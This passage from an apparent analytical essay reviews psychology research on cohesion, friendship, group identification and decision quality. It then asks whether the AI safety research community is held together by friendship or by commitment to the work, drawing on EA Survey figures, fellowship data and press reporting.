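Twelve of the 23 experimental tests come from two experiments that Zaccaro ran in the 1980s, one with Lowe and one with McCoy. Both varied liking and commitment separately, as Bernthal and Insko did, but measured performance. The experiment with Lowe used an additive task, in which the group's result is the sum of what its members produce. The effects were 0.25 to 0.42 when the compared groups differed mainly in commitment, and 0.05 and 0.13 when they differed mainly in liking.

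Zaccaro's experiment with McCoy is more relevant to decisions because it used a disjunctive task, in which a group succeeds if one member finds the right answer and the others accept it. Mullen and Copper list six comparisons from it, which together rank the four kinds of group. Groups high on both liking and commitment did best, followed by those high only on commitment, those low on both, and those high only on liking. Groups next to each other in the ranking didn't differ reliably, but the top and bottom groups clearly did (a correlation of 0.27). Zaccaro and McCoy argued that both components may need to be present before cohesion improves performance. Mullen and Copper disagree, and conclude that the evidence as a whole leans towards task commitment as the component that matters.

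In Zaccaro and McCoy's ranking, committed friends did at least as well as committed strangers at finding the right answer, while in Bernthal and Insko's experiment committed strangers reported the lowest levels of groupthink symptoms. The studies measured different outcomes, and people may sense more pressure to agree in a friendly group even when it is solving its problem well. If the five evaluators became friends and still cared as much about the tests, Zaccaro and McCoy's result gives no reason to expect worse answers from them. It gives some reason to worry about a group that stays friends but loses interest in the work.

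Whether cohesion raises or lowers performance can also depend on what the group is trying to achieve. Mullen and Copper left out two experiments, by Schachter and colleagues in 1951 and by Berkowitz in 1954, because these had also manipulated the group's standards of performance, but they report the results in a footnote. Cohesion raised performance where the standard favoured high output (0.27) and lowered it by about as much where the standard favoured low output (−0.29). In these experiments cohesion seems to have made people do more of whatever the group expected. By the same logic, a cohesive team would be more thorough than a loose one if its standard were to find every fault in a model, but more likely to finish by Friday if its standard were to meet that deadline. Neither experiment tested decisions, so this is an extrapolation.

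### Success as a cause of cohesion

When cohesive teams perform better, their performance may have caused the cohesion. People enjoy being in a group that does well, and they may grow fonder of their colleagues and keener on the work. To compare this effect with the effect of cohesion on performance, Mullen and Copper used seven studies that had measured both more than once, with gaps of 9 to 270 days.

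Early performance predicted later cohesion (a correlation of 0.51) better than early cohesion predicted later performance (0.25). The seven studies yielded ten pairs of these correlations, and the correlation between early performance and later cohesion was higher in nine of them. In Bakeman and Helmreich's study of teams in an undersea environment, for instance, it was 0.72, while the correlation between early cohesion and later performance was 0.13.

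Even the 0.25 overstates what cohesion did. Teams that were cohesive at the start were also performing somewhat better at the start (a correlation of 0.276), and good performers tended to remain good performers (0.639). These two facts alone would produce a correlation of 0.276 × 0.639, or about 0.18, between early cohesion and later performance, even if cohesion had no influence at all. To estimate what cohesion adds, subtract this from the observed figure and adjust for the initial overlap:

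(0.246 − 0.639 × 0.276) / (1 − 0.276²) ≈ 0.08

The same calculation for the effect of early performance on later cohesion, with 0.624 for the stability of cohesion over time, gives:

(0.505 − 0.624 × 0.276) / (1 − 0.276²) ≈ 0.36

On these estimates, the effect of success on cohesion is more than four times as strong as the reverse. Mullen and Copper advise caution, since the technique has many critics and can't rule out a third factor, such as a good coach who makes a team both happier and better. They accept that cohesion has some effect, because experimenters who created cohesion first and measured performance afterwards found an effect of about 0.22. Their view that success mainly builds cohesion also fits how the links changed over time. The link from performance to later cohesion was weaker when more time had passed, as it would be if the effect of success fades, while the link from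 cohesion to later performance didn't change.

If an institute found that its closest teams had the best records, it could not conclude that closeness had made them good, because success can also bring a team closer. The records would also be weak evidence of how good the teams' decisions were. A hockey team learns the score the same evening, but a team that judges whether an AI model is safe may wait years to find out if it was right. In the meantime, it can publish well, win grants and grow closer as a result.

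## How far can the finding about friendship be trusted?

The claim that friendship harms group decisions depends on a handful of short experiments, most of which had another purpose. A rival explanation is that the harm comes from people's identification with their group. In several studies, groups of friends did better than groups of acquaintances, sometimes at making decisions.

### Few studies, and a comparison between them

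The 1994 meta-analysis of decision quality used nine laboratory studies by Esser's count, too few to establish much. Suppose the correlation between how much a study relied on liking and how much cohesion helped its groups were −0.6. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.90 to +0.11, so chance alone could produce a correlation that strong. A meta-analysis that also accounts for the size of each study can detect weaker patterns, but one or two unusual studies can still create a pattern or hide one. In the invented example with five studies, leaving out the studies with the highest and lowest attraction ratings shrinks the correlation from −0.88 to −0.37.

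The conclusions about leadership, group size and the kind of cohesion are also based on the same few studies, so it is hard to tell these influences apart.

Random assignment within each experiment doesn't solve this problem, because nobody randomly assigned experimenters to create cohesion through liking or through the task. The comparison between their studies is therefore observational, even though each study is an experiment. The comparison is a good reason to run an experiment that varies both kinds of cohesion and measures decision quality, but it can't replace that experiment.

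### Liking made in a laboratory

Some experimenters created liking by telling strangers they would get on, but this could change more than liking. Turner and colleagues note that Courtright also told his cohesive groups that they should do well on the task, and told the others not to worry about it. Any difference between these groups could therefore come from confidence or effort rather than liking.

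It is also often unclear whether such procedures work. According to Turner and colleagues, groupthink experimenters who tried to vary cohesion frequently found no difference in how cohesive members said their group felt. Using real friends avoids this problem, but the three friends a participant brings may hardly know each other and may not think of themselves as a group.

Even real friends had little at stake in these experiments. Leana's groups had 20 minutes to decide which of five employees an imaginary company should lay off, and nobody lost a job or had to defend the choice a year later. Long-term friends at work have more to lose from a quarrel, but also more reason to trust that their friendship will survive one. We can't tell from these experiments which matters more.

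Mullen and Copper found a stronger link between cohesion and performance in studies that measured members' feelings than in studies that tried to create cohesion. Cohesion created in a laboratory may be weaker than cohesion in real groups, in which case the benefits and harms of cohesion could both be larger outside the laboratory. But success also makes people feel closer, which would inflate the link in the studies that measured feelings.

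### Identification as the rival explanation

According to social identity theory, people can like each other because they belong to the same group, which psychologists call social attraction or group-based liking. An evaluator may come to like a new colleague within minutes because they are on the same team, and lose interest in her if she leaves for a competitor. Friendship is a tie to a particular person, so it can survive a change of employer.

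Experimenters who assemble friends, or tell people they'll get on, may produce both kinds of liking. If identification causes the harm, friendship may only look harmful because friends often see themselves as a group. The five evaluators are strangers with a strong commitment to their work, so they should be fairly safe if friendship is the cause. But if identification is the cause, they could be at risk as soon as they start to think of themselves as *the* evaluation team and care how the team looks.

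In 1998, Hogg and Hains compared friendship with group-based liking in four-person discussion groups. Their result is usually summarized as showing that symptoms of groupthink were associated with group-based liking and not with friendship. This is the most direct evidence for the rival explanation, but it concerns symptoms rather than decision quality.

The Nixon White House is the best-known candidate for identification without friendship. Raven found its members loyal but often not fond of each other. Turner and colleagues report that Raven attributed the groupthink to low political self-esteem, since none of these subordinates had ever won elected office and their standing depended on staying close to Nixon. Janis replied that the core group did get on. His case rested partly on John Dean's relationship with Haldeman and Ehrlichman, two other members of the core, which Raven had described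 as negative but Janis argued was positive when they made the crucial decisions.

Both men could be right, since a larger group of rivals can contain a small core of friends. But Janis considered Watergate his best example of groupthink, so doubts about friendship within the Watergate group are a problem for a theory that relies so heavily on esprit de corps. Esser describes a similar argument to Raven's, which 't Hart made about the Iran–Contra affair. 't Hart thought that strong ties to a leader could make people comply in advance without any esprit de corps.

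### Group labels and a threat

Turner and colleagues (1992) tried to create identification directly. They put 180 students into 60 groups of three. Members of the high-cohesion groups wore name tags with a group name such as "Barracuda" or "Rattler" and spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups had no names and listed their differences.

The researchers also varied whether the group's image was under threat. They told the high-threat groups that a camera was filming them, and that classes and companies would use the recordings of dysfunctional groups as training material. The low-threat groups were told they were trying out a pilot case.

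Each group then had to solve a problem on an assembly line, where work piled up at the station of an ageing employee called Joe. Coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, which the case ruled out, scored 1. Removing Joe, the solution most groups drift towards, scored 3, and rotating everyone through the stations each hour scored 7. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
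|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would expect, but groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly. Groups with only one of the two produced better solutions, although the difference was statistically reliable only for groups with threat but no cohesion. Averaged over both levels of threat, cohesive groups scored 2.9 and the others 3.1, so an experimenter who varied only cohesion might have concluded that it doesn't matter. Janis had suggested that loose groups under no pressure may bargain for their own positions instead of solving the problem. These groups may also not have tried very hard.

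The members' reports don't fit Janis's account of how cohesion causes harm. Members of cohesive groups said they were more comfortable raising points that others might dislike, and they also saw less risk in their solution. The cohesive groups under threat performed poorly but did not report the most symptoms of groupthink. If these reports are accurate, a team could feel open and confident while producing poor work, and a survey about how free people feel to speak wouldn't reveal the problem.

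In a third experiment, all 41 groups had names and name tags, and the researchers varied only the threat. Solutions averaged 3.66 without the threat and 2.17 with it. The researchers then gave some of the threatened groups an excuse by playing background music and saying it would probably hurt their performance. These groups averaged 3.68, although the music had made no difference in a pretest.

Turner and colleagues conclude that cohesive groups under threat protect a positive image of themselves, and can think properly again once they have something else to blame for failure. But the excuse may also have helped by relieving each student's private fear of looking foolish. Every group in the experiment was cohesive, so the experiment can't show that a shared identity is needed for the effect.

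The group labels may have increased liking among members as well as identification with the group. In the first experiment, the labels had no effect on how cohesive members said their group was, so the researchers ran a second one with 24 groups and standard questionnaires. This time the labelled groups scored higher on cohesion, but the questionnaires asked people how much they liked the others and whether they would socialise with them outside class, as well as whether they wanted to stay in the group. The study shows that a group with no history of friendship can decide badly when its image is at stake, but it doesn't show that identification does harm without liking.

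### Members who dissent because they care

Identification can also help a group. People who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely, but they also have more reason to object when a norm is harming it. *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, a 2008 paper by the psychologist Dominic Packer, distinguishes dissent, which means challenging a norm to change it, from disengagement, which means distancing oneself from the group. Members who no longer care about the group can drift away instead of arguing for change.

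Packer tested this in 2009. Strongly identified members who thought the group had a serious problem voiced their concern whether or not they expected others to agree. In 2010 Packer and Chasteen reported four more studies. In two experiments, strongly identified people were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. Another study found the same pattern in people's actual comments in what seemed to be an online chat room.

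*To dissent and protect*, a later paper, predicted that members who disagreed with their group would speak up more if they identified strongly with it, but only when its position made them fear for the group's future. The first study found this among Republicans.

These results weaken the claim that identification silences people, but they concern members who already see a problem. Identification could still make problems harder to see, especially for someone who is proud of the group. The kind of threat probably matters too. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the students faced public embarrassment, which admitting to weak work would have made worse. Packer and Chasteen asked people to think about damage from the group's own norms, which an objection could help prevent. An evaluator who loves her team might therefore report a flaw that could ruin its next project, but defend the same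 work when a journalist criticises it.

### Cohesion in the historical cases

Janis based his theory of groupthink on political fiascoes, so if cohesion matters as much as he thought, its influence should be visible in those cases. Esser describes two attempts to check this. In 1989, McCauley looked for the antecedents that best distinguished groupthink from good decisions in Janis's cases. He divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly that the United States needed a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink. They then carefully compared the possible responses and chose a naval blockade, a process Janis had treated as a model of good decision-making.

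This is close to a comparison within one group. The advisers' liking for each other probably didn't change much between the two decisions, so it can't easily explain why one was hasty and the other careful. The number of antecedents doesn't explain it either, since McCauley found six of his eight in the first decision and five in the second, while Pearl Harbor had only three and still counted as groupthink. He concluded that the best predictors were structural: insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and members who are too alike.

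Tetlock and colleagues (1992) studied Janis's seven original cases and three more that he had suggested as candidates. They applied a method called a Q-sort to accounts by historians and other writers. In a Q-sort, a coder ranks descriptions of a group by how well each fits the account. They then compared the pattern for each case with ideal patterns for groupthink and for careful decision-making. The results agreed with Janis on all seven original cases.

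They didn't support his explanation, however. Tetlock and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the strength of each link in his chain of causes. Faults in the group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, but cohesion and stressful situations were only weakly linked to it. The researchers suggested a simpler version of the theory that leaves out cohesion and stress.

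A case with a good outcome supports the same conclusion. Neck and Moorhead studied the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean and found five of Janis's antecedents of groupthink, including cohesion, but no symptoms. They attributed this mostly to the jury's methodical procedure.

Ten cases are very few for a model with several causes. The groups may also have been too similar for cohesion to show an effect, since presidents tend to choose close advisers. If every group in a sample is fairly cohesive, cohesion can't explain the differences between them, even if it is necessary for groupthink, as Janis believed. The accounts have gaps too, and official investigators reporting on an accident have no particular reason to record who was friends with whom. Esser and Lindoerfer found little evidence of mutual liking among the people who decided to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*,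 but Aldag and Fuller point out that none of the statements coded for that study concerned cohesion, whether high or low.

Friendship could also contribute to the structural faults. People who recruit their friends get colleagues with similar backgrounds, and a close circle may stop inviting outsiders. A statistical model that treats similarity and insulation as separate causes would miss these indirect effects of friendship. But the structural faults would still be easier to fix, since a team can invite an outside reviewer while keeping its friendships intact.

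### When friends do better

*Interpersonal Relationships and Task Performance* (Jehn and Shah, 1997) compared groups of friends with groups of acquaintances on a decision-making task and a manual one. The friends did better on both, largely because they were more committed and cooperated more. Friendship therefore seems to have helped partly by increasing task cohesion. If so, an analysis of friendship's effect that controls for commitment will miss one of the ways friendship helps.

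The largest test of friendship itself is the 2018 meta-analysis by Chung and colleagues, which covered 1,016 groups. In it, groups of friends outperformed groups of acquaintances by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. If scores in both kinds of group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen group of friends would beat a randomly chosen group of acquaintances about 59% of the time. The advantage is real but small for anyone choosing a single team.

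The estimate may also depend on how the researchers selected and analysed the studies. *Do Friends Perform Better?* (Chung, 2015), an earlier thesis on the same question, reported an advantage of 0.45 from 24 studies of 924 teams. Adding two studies and 92 groups is unlikely to explain the drop to 0.31 on its own. In a simple average weighted by the number of groups, acquaintances would have to outperform friends by more than a full standard deviation in the added groups. The set of studies or the calculations probably changed in other ways too.

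It is hard to tell whether the advantage extends to decisions. According to a commentary from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, it holds for cognitive work such as making joint decisions. But in Chung's thesis, the benefit of friendship depended on whether a group was trying to produce as much as possible or to find the best answer. Robert Lount, a co-author of the 2018 paper, is more cautious about groups looking for the best answer. In CBIA's *Workplace Teams Work Better with Help from Your Friends*, a business association's report on the research, he says strangers may have an upside there because they are more likely to disagree constructively and less likely to go along with the crowd.

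The findings on group size also seem to conflict. Grabmeier reports that friends' advantage was greater in larger groups, while the 1994 meta-analysis found that cohesion did more harm to decisions in larger groups. One explanation is that large groups have more trouble coordinating and getting everyone to do their share, and friendship helps with both, but one person's silence is easier to overlook in a large discussion. Friendship could therefore help a team collect data but hurt its decisions about what the data mean.

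Thompson and Kray (1998) found that groups of friends cooperated more in a social dilemma, where each person gains by contributing less but everyone loses if all do so. But in the same project, cohesive groups that the authorities had treated with little respect were more likely than other groups to put more into a failing course of action. As in Turner and colleagues' experiments, cohesion did harm when combined with something that could make the group feel belittled.

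The wider research on performance also supports a larger role for friendship than the 1994 figures did. Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Cohesion and performance in groups*, repeated the analysis with newer methods and distinguished several types of performance. They found that liking, commitment to the task and group pride were each independently related to performance, whereas Mullen and Copper had found little independent contribution from liking. In more recent pooled results, task cohesion is still more strongly linked to performance than social cohesion is, and group pride matters more than researchers had expected. The claim that friendship adds nothing is now hard to defend, though commitment is probably the safer thing for a manager to encourage.

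None of this refutes the finding on decision quality, because friends could produce more and still make worse decisions. But in Jehn and Shah's study, groups of friends did better on a decision task, and in the study by Gruenfeld and colleagues, familiarity helped groups whose members held different clues. There is therefore no good case for a general rule that friends make bad decisions. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that friendship can be a risk when nothing in the group's procedures or leadership encourages people to disagree.

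### From a small group to a field

Almost all these findings come from groups small enough to sit round a table. A grant panel that meets for a day to rank twenty proposals is fairly similar to the laboratory groups, and so is a research team deciding whether a result is ready to publish. Unlike laboratory participants, their members have real expertise and will often meet again, but they too discuss a shared decision face to face, and one person's silence can change the outcome.

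A field of several thousand people doesn't make decisions in a single meeting where a leader sums up the discussion. People who disagree can publish a criticism, find another funder or start a new organisation, whereas the students in an experiment could only speak or keep quiet. We can learn little from research on small groups about how well these options work.

Friendship also can't connect a whole field the way it connects a team. Everyone in a group of five can be friends with everyone else, but someone with 100 close friends in a field of 5,000 would be friends with only 2% of her colleagues. *Too Close to Speak Up?* examines how the density of ties among members of work teams affects their willingness to raise concerns, but a density that is ordinary in a team is impossible in a large field. Shared identity doesn't have this limit, because thousands of people who have never met can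 all see themselves as members of the same movement. The identification explanation thus extends to a field more naturally than the friendship explanation does, though experiments on groups of three can't show that it holds there.

Effects can also differ between individuals, teams and whole fields. *A Meta-Analysis of Cohesion and Performance* (Gully, Devine and Whitney, 1995) combined 46 studies and found that the link between cohesion and performance depended on whether researchers analysed individuals or whole groups. For example, the people who feel closest to their team might do the best work within it, even if close teams did no better than others. Likewise, a correlation across teams can't show that a close-knit field decides worse than a loose one. Testing that would require comparing many fields.

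The same kind of tie can have opposite effects depending on whether it is to a team or to the whole organisation. In *Do Group and Organizational Identification Help*, Groenen and de Haas studied how teams come to share a view of their organisation's strategy. They found that teams agreed with each other more when members identified with the whole organisation, and less when members identified with their own team. Loyalty to small teams might therefore protect a field from agreeing too early, while making each team worse at questioning itself.

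One mechanism does apply to groups of any size. *Making better decisions in groups* explains that pooling people's judgements improves accuracy less when those judgements are correlated, because shared errors don't cancel out. Suppose *n* people estimate the probability that a safety method will fail, each estimate is equally reliable, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average from this number of independent people:

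n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, five people are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and 1,000 people are equivalent to just under 5. Adding more people can never raise this number above 1/*r*, which is 5 here. If the correlation fell to 0.05, 1,000 people would be equivalent to almost 20.

If the errors of a large field's members are correlated, its collective judgment can be much less reliable than its size suggests, even if most members have never met. Friendship could raise this correlation, but so could a common training programme, the same few influential essays, or dependence on the same funder. If those are the main causes, keeping friends off the same panel would do little to reduce the errors that panel members share with the rest of the field.

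## Is the AI safety community held together by friendship or by research?

No published study seems to have measured friendship and commitment to the work separately among AI safety researchers, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence about how people enter the field, why they stay, and what they do together. If friendship is the main bond, people should mostly arrive through friends, drift away when those friends do, and spend much of their shared time on things other than research. If research is, they should arrive because of the problem or because they are good at working on it, stay as long as the work seems worth doing, and meet mainly to do it.

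These tests can give different results for the same person. Someone who first went to a reading group because her flatmate took her may stay for ten years to work on the problem, and the reverse can also happen. Pay, status and identification with the movement also keep people in the field.

### How readers became a social circle

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, grew out of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. For these researchers, the first tie was probably to ideas they had read.

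Readers then began to meet and live together. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) reports that rationalist group houses appeared in cities such as New York and Boston, and that meetings spread to Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. MIRI was based in Berkeley. Lighthaven, a former hotel there with five buildings and a small park, is the rationalists' de facto headquarters, according to the same article. Personal contacts also shaped the early AI industry. In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, which helped them get started.

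Effective altruism spread from Britain to the Bay Area, where many of OpenAI's early safety staff joined it. The movement began with causes such as malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, but it took risks from AI seriously before most other donors. Transformer notes that effective altruists dominate AI safety, though they are only a small part of global health and animal welfare work.

Transformer also reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. In rationalist and effective-altruist circles, it says, some researchers live with, date and talk online to only one another. This is a reporter's impression, with no count to support it. But Transformer is unlikely to be hostile to the community, since it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),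 a large funder with ties to effective altruism. The article adds that academics often date each other too.

The field's isolation may explain much of this closeness. Until recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, and its researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade. When only a few dozen people think a research problem is real, they will probably socialize with each other. Some of the friendships therefore result from the shared work, so their existence doesn't show that friendship came first or matters more.

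### An epistemic community

In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University began to map the AI safety field. According to *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023), they first identified the research, fellowships, community projects and institutions that funders were supporting, then described what this support had produced. They found "a tightly networked series of communities".

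In the full study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (concern for the far future) have merged into a single "epistemic community", one that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: community building through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

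They say that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and give the example of an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group to find like-minded people, reads books about AI risk with them, and discovers the online forums. The discussions there persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members post on the forums. Her social life, her career and the research she reads all come from the same network, and she might find it hard to say which of them keeps her in it.

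The study starts from funding, so it is best at finding organisations that share funders. It could easily miss a professor who studies AI safety on an ordinary university grant, which could make the field look more tightly knit than it is. The study also describes practices and doesn't count friendships, so its main finding fits group identification or commitment to the work at least as well as friendship.

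Ahmed adds that most AI safety advocates come from these communities, but that a growing number of newcomers have no connection to effective altruism or longtermism. The newcomers still have to pass through institutions that the older communities shaped.

### How people enter

The best figures on personal ties come from the EA Survey, which has been conducted among effective altruists every year or two since 2014. Effective altruism is one of the AI safety field's sources, but the survey doesn't single out AI safety researchers. Its respondents include people who work on malaria or farm animals and people who only donate, and many AI safety researchers have never considered themselves effective altruists.

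In 2024, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact. This was narrowly the most common answer, ahead of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice (15.8%), and a book, article or blog post (12.7%). Of the 201 people who gave details about the contact, 35% named a friend and 17% a family member or partner. If they are typical, only about 6% of all respondents first heard of the movement from a friend.

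Personal ties matter more at the next stage, when people get involved. When asked what had been important in getting them involved, 45% of respondents chose personal contact with effective altruists, up from about 30% between 2014 and 2020. Respondents could choose several answers, and 59% chose 80,000 Hours. The most involved respondents chose personal contact more often than the least involved (61% against 27%). So most people seem to find the movement without a friend's help, but those who become deeply involved have often met members along the way.

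These numbers depend partly on how the survey reached people. Nearly a fifth of respondents found the survey through 80,000 Hours, and without them the share who credited 80,000 Hours with getting them involved falls from 59% to 53%. People who have lost touch with the movement are also less likely to fill in the survey, and some of them may have left because they never made friends there.

Technical researchers now usually enter AI safety through a fellowship. One of the best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years and that it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Donors funded much of this route. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of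 millions of dollars over a decade on grants and non-profits, creating a talent pipeline into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

A programme with thousands of applicants can't select mainly by friendship, because its staff won't know most of them. But skill may not be the only criterion. Employers in the field often look for "mission alignment", a sincere concern about the risks from AI, and completing a fellowship is one way to demonstrate it. This selects for commitment to the work, and perhaps also for looking and sounding like a member of the community, which is much easier for someone who has spent two years in its reading groups.

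Friendship probably matters more outside research. Organisations can hire an accountant or a lawyer from anywhere, but they usually want programme managers and people who recruit for the field to know it well already. Few fellowships exist for such people, and hundreds may apply for a single job without any of them meeting the organisation's expectations, so personal connections seem to be the most promising way in. This claim rests on anecdotes from people who hire and train staff, not on hiring data. If these people are right, the staff who run programmes and events may have closer social ties than researchers do.

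### Why people stay

The 2024 EA Survey also asked what had most improved people's ability to do good in the previous year. Personal contact was the most common answer, chosen by 42% of those who selected at least one factor, ahead of 80,000 Hours (34%) and the movement's EA Global and EAGx conferences (23%). The most involved respondents again chose personal contact far more often than the least involved (61% against 18%).

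These figures measure usefulness rather than attachment, so they don't show that personal bonds keep the movement together, although they are sometimes used to suggest this. A personal contact in the survey could be a close friend or a researcher who once spent half an hour pointing out a bug in someone's experiment. People who have been in the movement longer have also had more time to make contacts, which alone would produce a correlation between involvement and personal contact. About 40% of respondents in the older cohorts chose personal contact, compared with 30% in the newest.

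MATS reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organisation in the field. The simplest explanation is that MATS admits people who already want to do this work and makes them better at it. But participants also leave with friends who share their interests and are looking for the same jobs, so some may stay in the field because of those friends.

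The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to fellowships in general. According to a 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical fellowships that year. If 80% of them took full-time jobs in AI safety, they would outnumber all the people found working in the field in a 2025 count. Either that count missed most of the field, or many fellows attend more than one programme or go on to do something else.

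Some people stay for pay, funding or access to models rather than out of friendship or commitment. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer, and many researchers believe they can work on the most advanced models only inside a company. In a 2024 paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a dry account of why academics had taken up its most fashionable branch: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." This is instrumental cohesion in Tziner's sense, and it can fill a research group with people who would willingly change subject if the grants went elsewhere.

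To tell whether friendship or research holds people together, one would need to see what they do when they can't both stay with their friends and continue their work. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI wound down its main technical research programme the same year. It would suggest friendship was important if former staff mostly followed their colleagues into new jobs, and that research was if they spread out to whichever groups were doing the most similar work. Some cases would still be hard to interpret. A group of OpenAI staff left together to found Anthropic, as close friends might, but so would colleagues who agreed about safety and disagreed with their employer.

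### What people do together

The clearest evidence for task ties is the amount of organised work. A count of organisations in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time staff in the field, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Estimates for 2022 from the same source were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Most of these people work with colleagues to produce things such as tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for inspecting models, or advice to governments.

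Even if nobody had left since 2022, 700 of the 1,100 people (64%) would have arrived within three years, and with normal turnover the share would be higher. A more thorough search may explain some of the growth, but most people in the field are very likely fairly new. They can't have the ten-year friendships that accounts of the early community describe, though three years is long enough to make close friends.

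The totals are rough. Organisations were found partly with an AI search tool, and staff numbers were estimated from their websites. The count missed researchers who work on safety without calling it that, as well as many Chinese groups. It listed ten staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, while a researcher there put the figure at about 18.

Even so, the list helps show how far accounts of Bay Area life apply to the whole field. Seven well-known non-profits in the area (Redwood Research, METR, the Alignment Research Center, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety, MATS and Constellation) account for about 100 of the 620 technical staff on it. University groups account for about 130, four large AI companies for 90, and the UK's AI Security Institute for 50. Most of the others work at smaller non-profits and start-ups in California, London and elsewhere. The densest social scene therefore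 includes a fairly small part of the field, although it may have disproportionate influence.

Researchers also work together across organisations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties in a network of AI safety and ethics researchers linked two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Co-authorship data doesn't show whether the researchers like each other.

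Much of this activity also creates friendships. Fellows spend weeks or months learning together, often in a new city, and one programme manager says that six months on a fellowship in the Bay Area gave her the connections her job requires. In shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, people from different organisations use the same kitchen. A fellowship also strengthens commitment to the task, as do many of the laboratory procedures meant to make people like each other.

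The speed of AI research may have made conferences more social. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a machine learning conference takes place. If attendees have already read the results, meeting people is a larger part of the reason to go. In the 2024 EA Survey, 32% of those who answered had made a valuable new connection through an effective altruism conference, slightly more than had made one through an existing contact.

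### The lonely edge

The picture of one big circle of friends fits only part of the community. In 2019, the EA Survey asked how many people in the movement respondents would feel comfortable asking for a favour. The most common answer was none, followed by one or two. The answers depended heavily on how involved people were:

| Involvement in effective altruism | Share with more than ten such people |
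|---|---|
| Highest level, such as working at an effective-altruist organisation | 60.7% |
| Next level, such as attending a conference and often using the ideas in career decisions | 13.7% |
| Any lower level | under 2% |

Part of this contrast comes from how the survey defines involvement, since someone who helps lead a group full time will know more people. The gap is still large enough to matter. The people at the centre, who are the most likely to hand out grants and run programmes, have far more personal ties than the rest, and an average alone would not show this difference.

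Connections may also have become harder to make. In 2024, 31% of respondents said none of the listed sources had led to a valuable new connection in the previous year, compared with 19% in 2022 and 12% in 2020. Among the least involved respondents, 55% said this.

In a survey of people in AI safety in Australia and New Zealand, two thirds said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected. Both countries are far from Berkeley and London, so the result can't stand for the whole field. People can also feel lonely with plenty of friends. Still, if friendship were the main thing keeping these respondents in AI safety, fewer of them would probably feel this way. Commitment to the problem, or identification with the people working on it, seems a better explanation for why they have stayed, though the survey could not include anyone who had already left.

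### Different parts, different bonds

The mix of friendship and commitment probably varies a good deal across parts of the community. The ratings below are judgements, and only some are supported by data.

| Part of the community | Friendship | Commitment to the work | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing Bay Area non-profits | High | High | Mostly journalists' descriptions |
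| Safety teams in AI companies | High among early staff, unknown among recent hires | High, mixed with pay and access to models | Press interviews |
| University groups | Probably ordinary for academia | High, mixed with career needs | Remarks by academics, and conference data on who publishes with whom |
| Government institutes | Probably lower | Probably high | Inference from how they hire |
| Remote newcomers | Low | Varies, often without a team | Survey data, mostly on effective altruists |

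At the older Bay Area non-profits, colleagues may also be housemates, partners or former classmates, and most joined when doing so brought little prestige. These non-profits most closely match the high-friendship, high-commitment groups in Zaccaro and McCoy's experiment, which did at least as well as any other kind. The comparison is limited because students in an experiment part ways afterwards, while these colleagues may live with someone whose research plan they have just criticised.

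It is harder to say whether friendship or research holds company safety teams together. Their early members often came from the same circles as the non-profits, but the companies now recruit from a much wider pool. Transformer reports that from around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. With fewer formal channels, people inside and outside the companies may rely more on friendships to stay in touch about research, even as new hires make each team less like a group of old friends.

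University groups have their own forms of cohesion, which don't depend on involvement in communities such as LessWrong. A doctoral student depends on her supervisor for years and may work late with the same few people. Saphra, who works on interpretability at Harvard, calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia isn't short of students. As more students choose the topic because it is popular, average commitment to preventing severe harm may fall while the amount of research grows.

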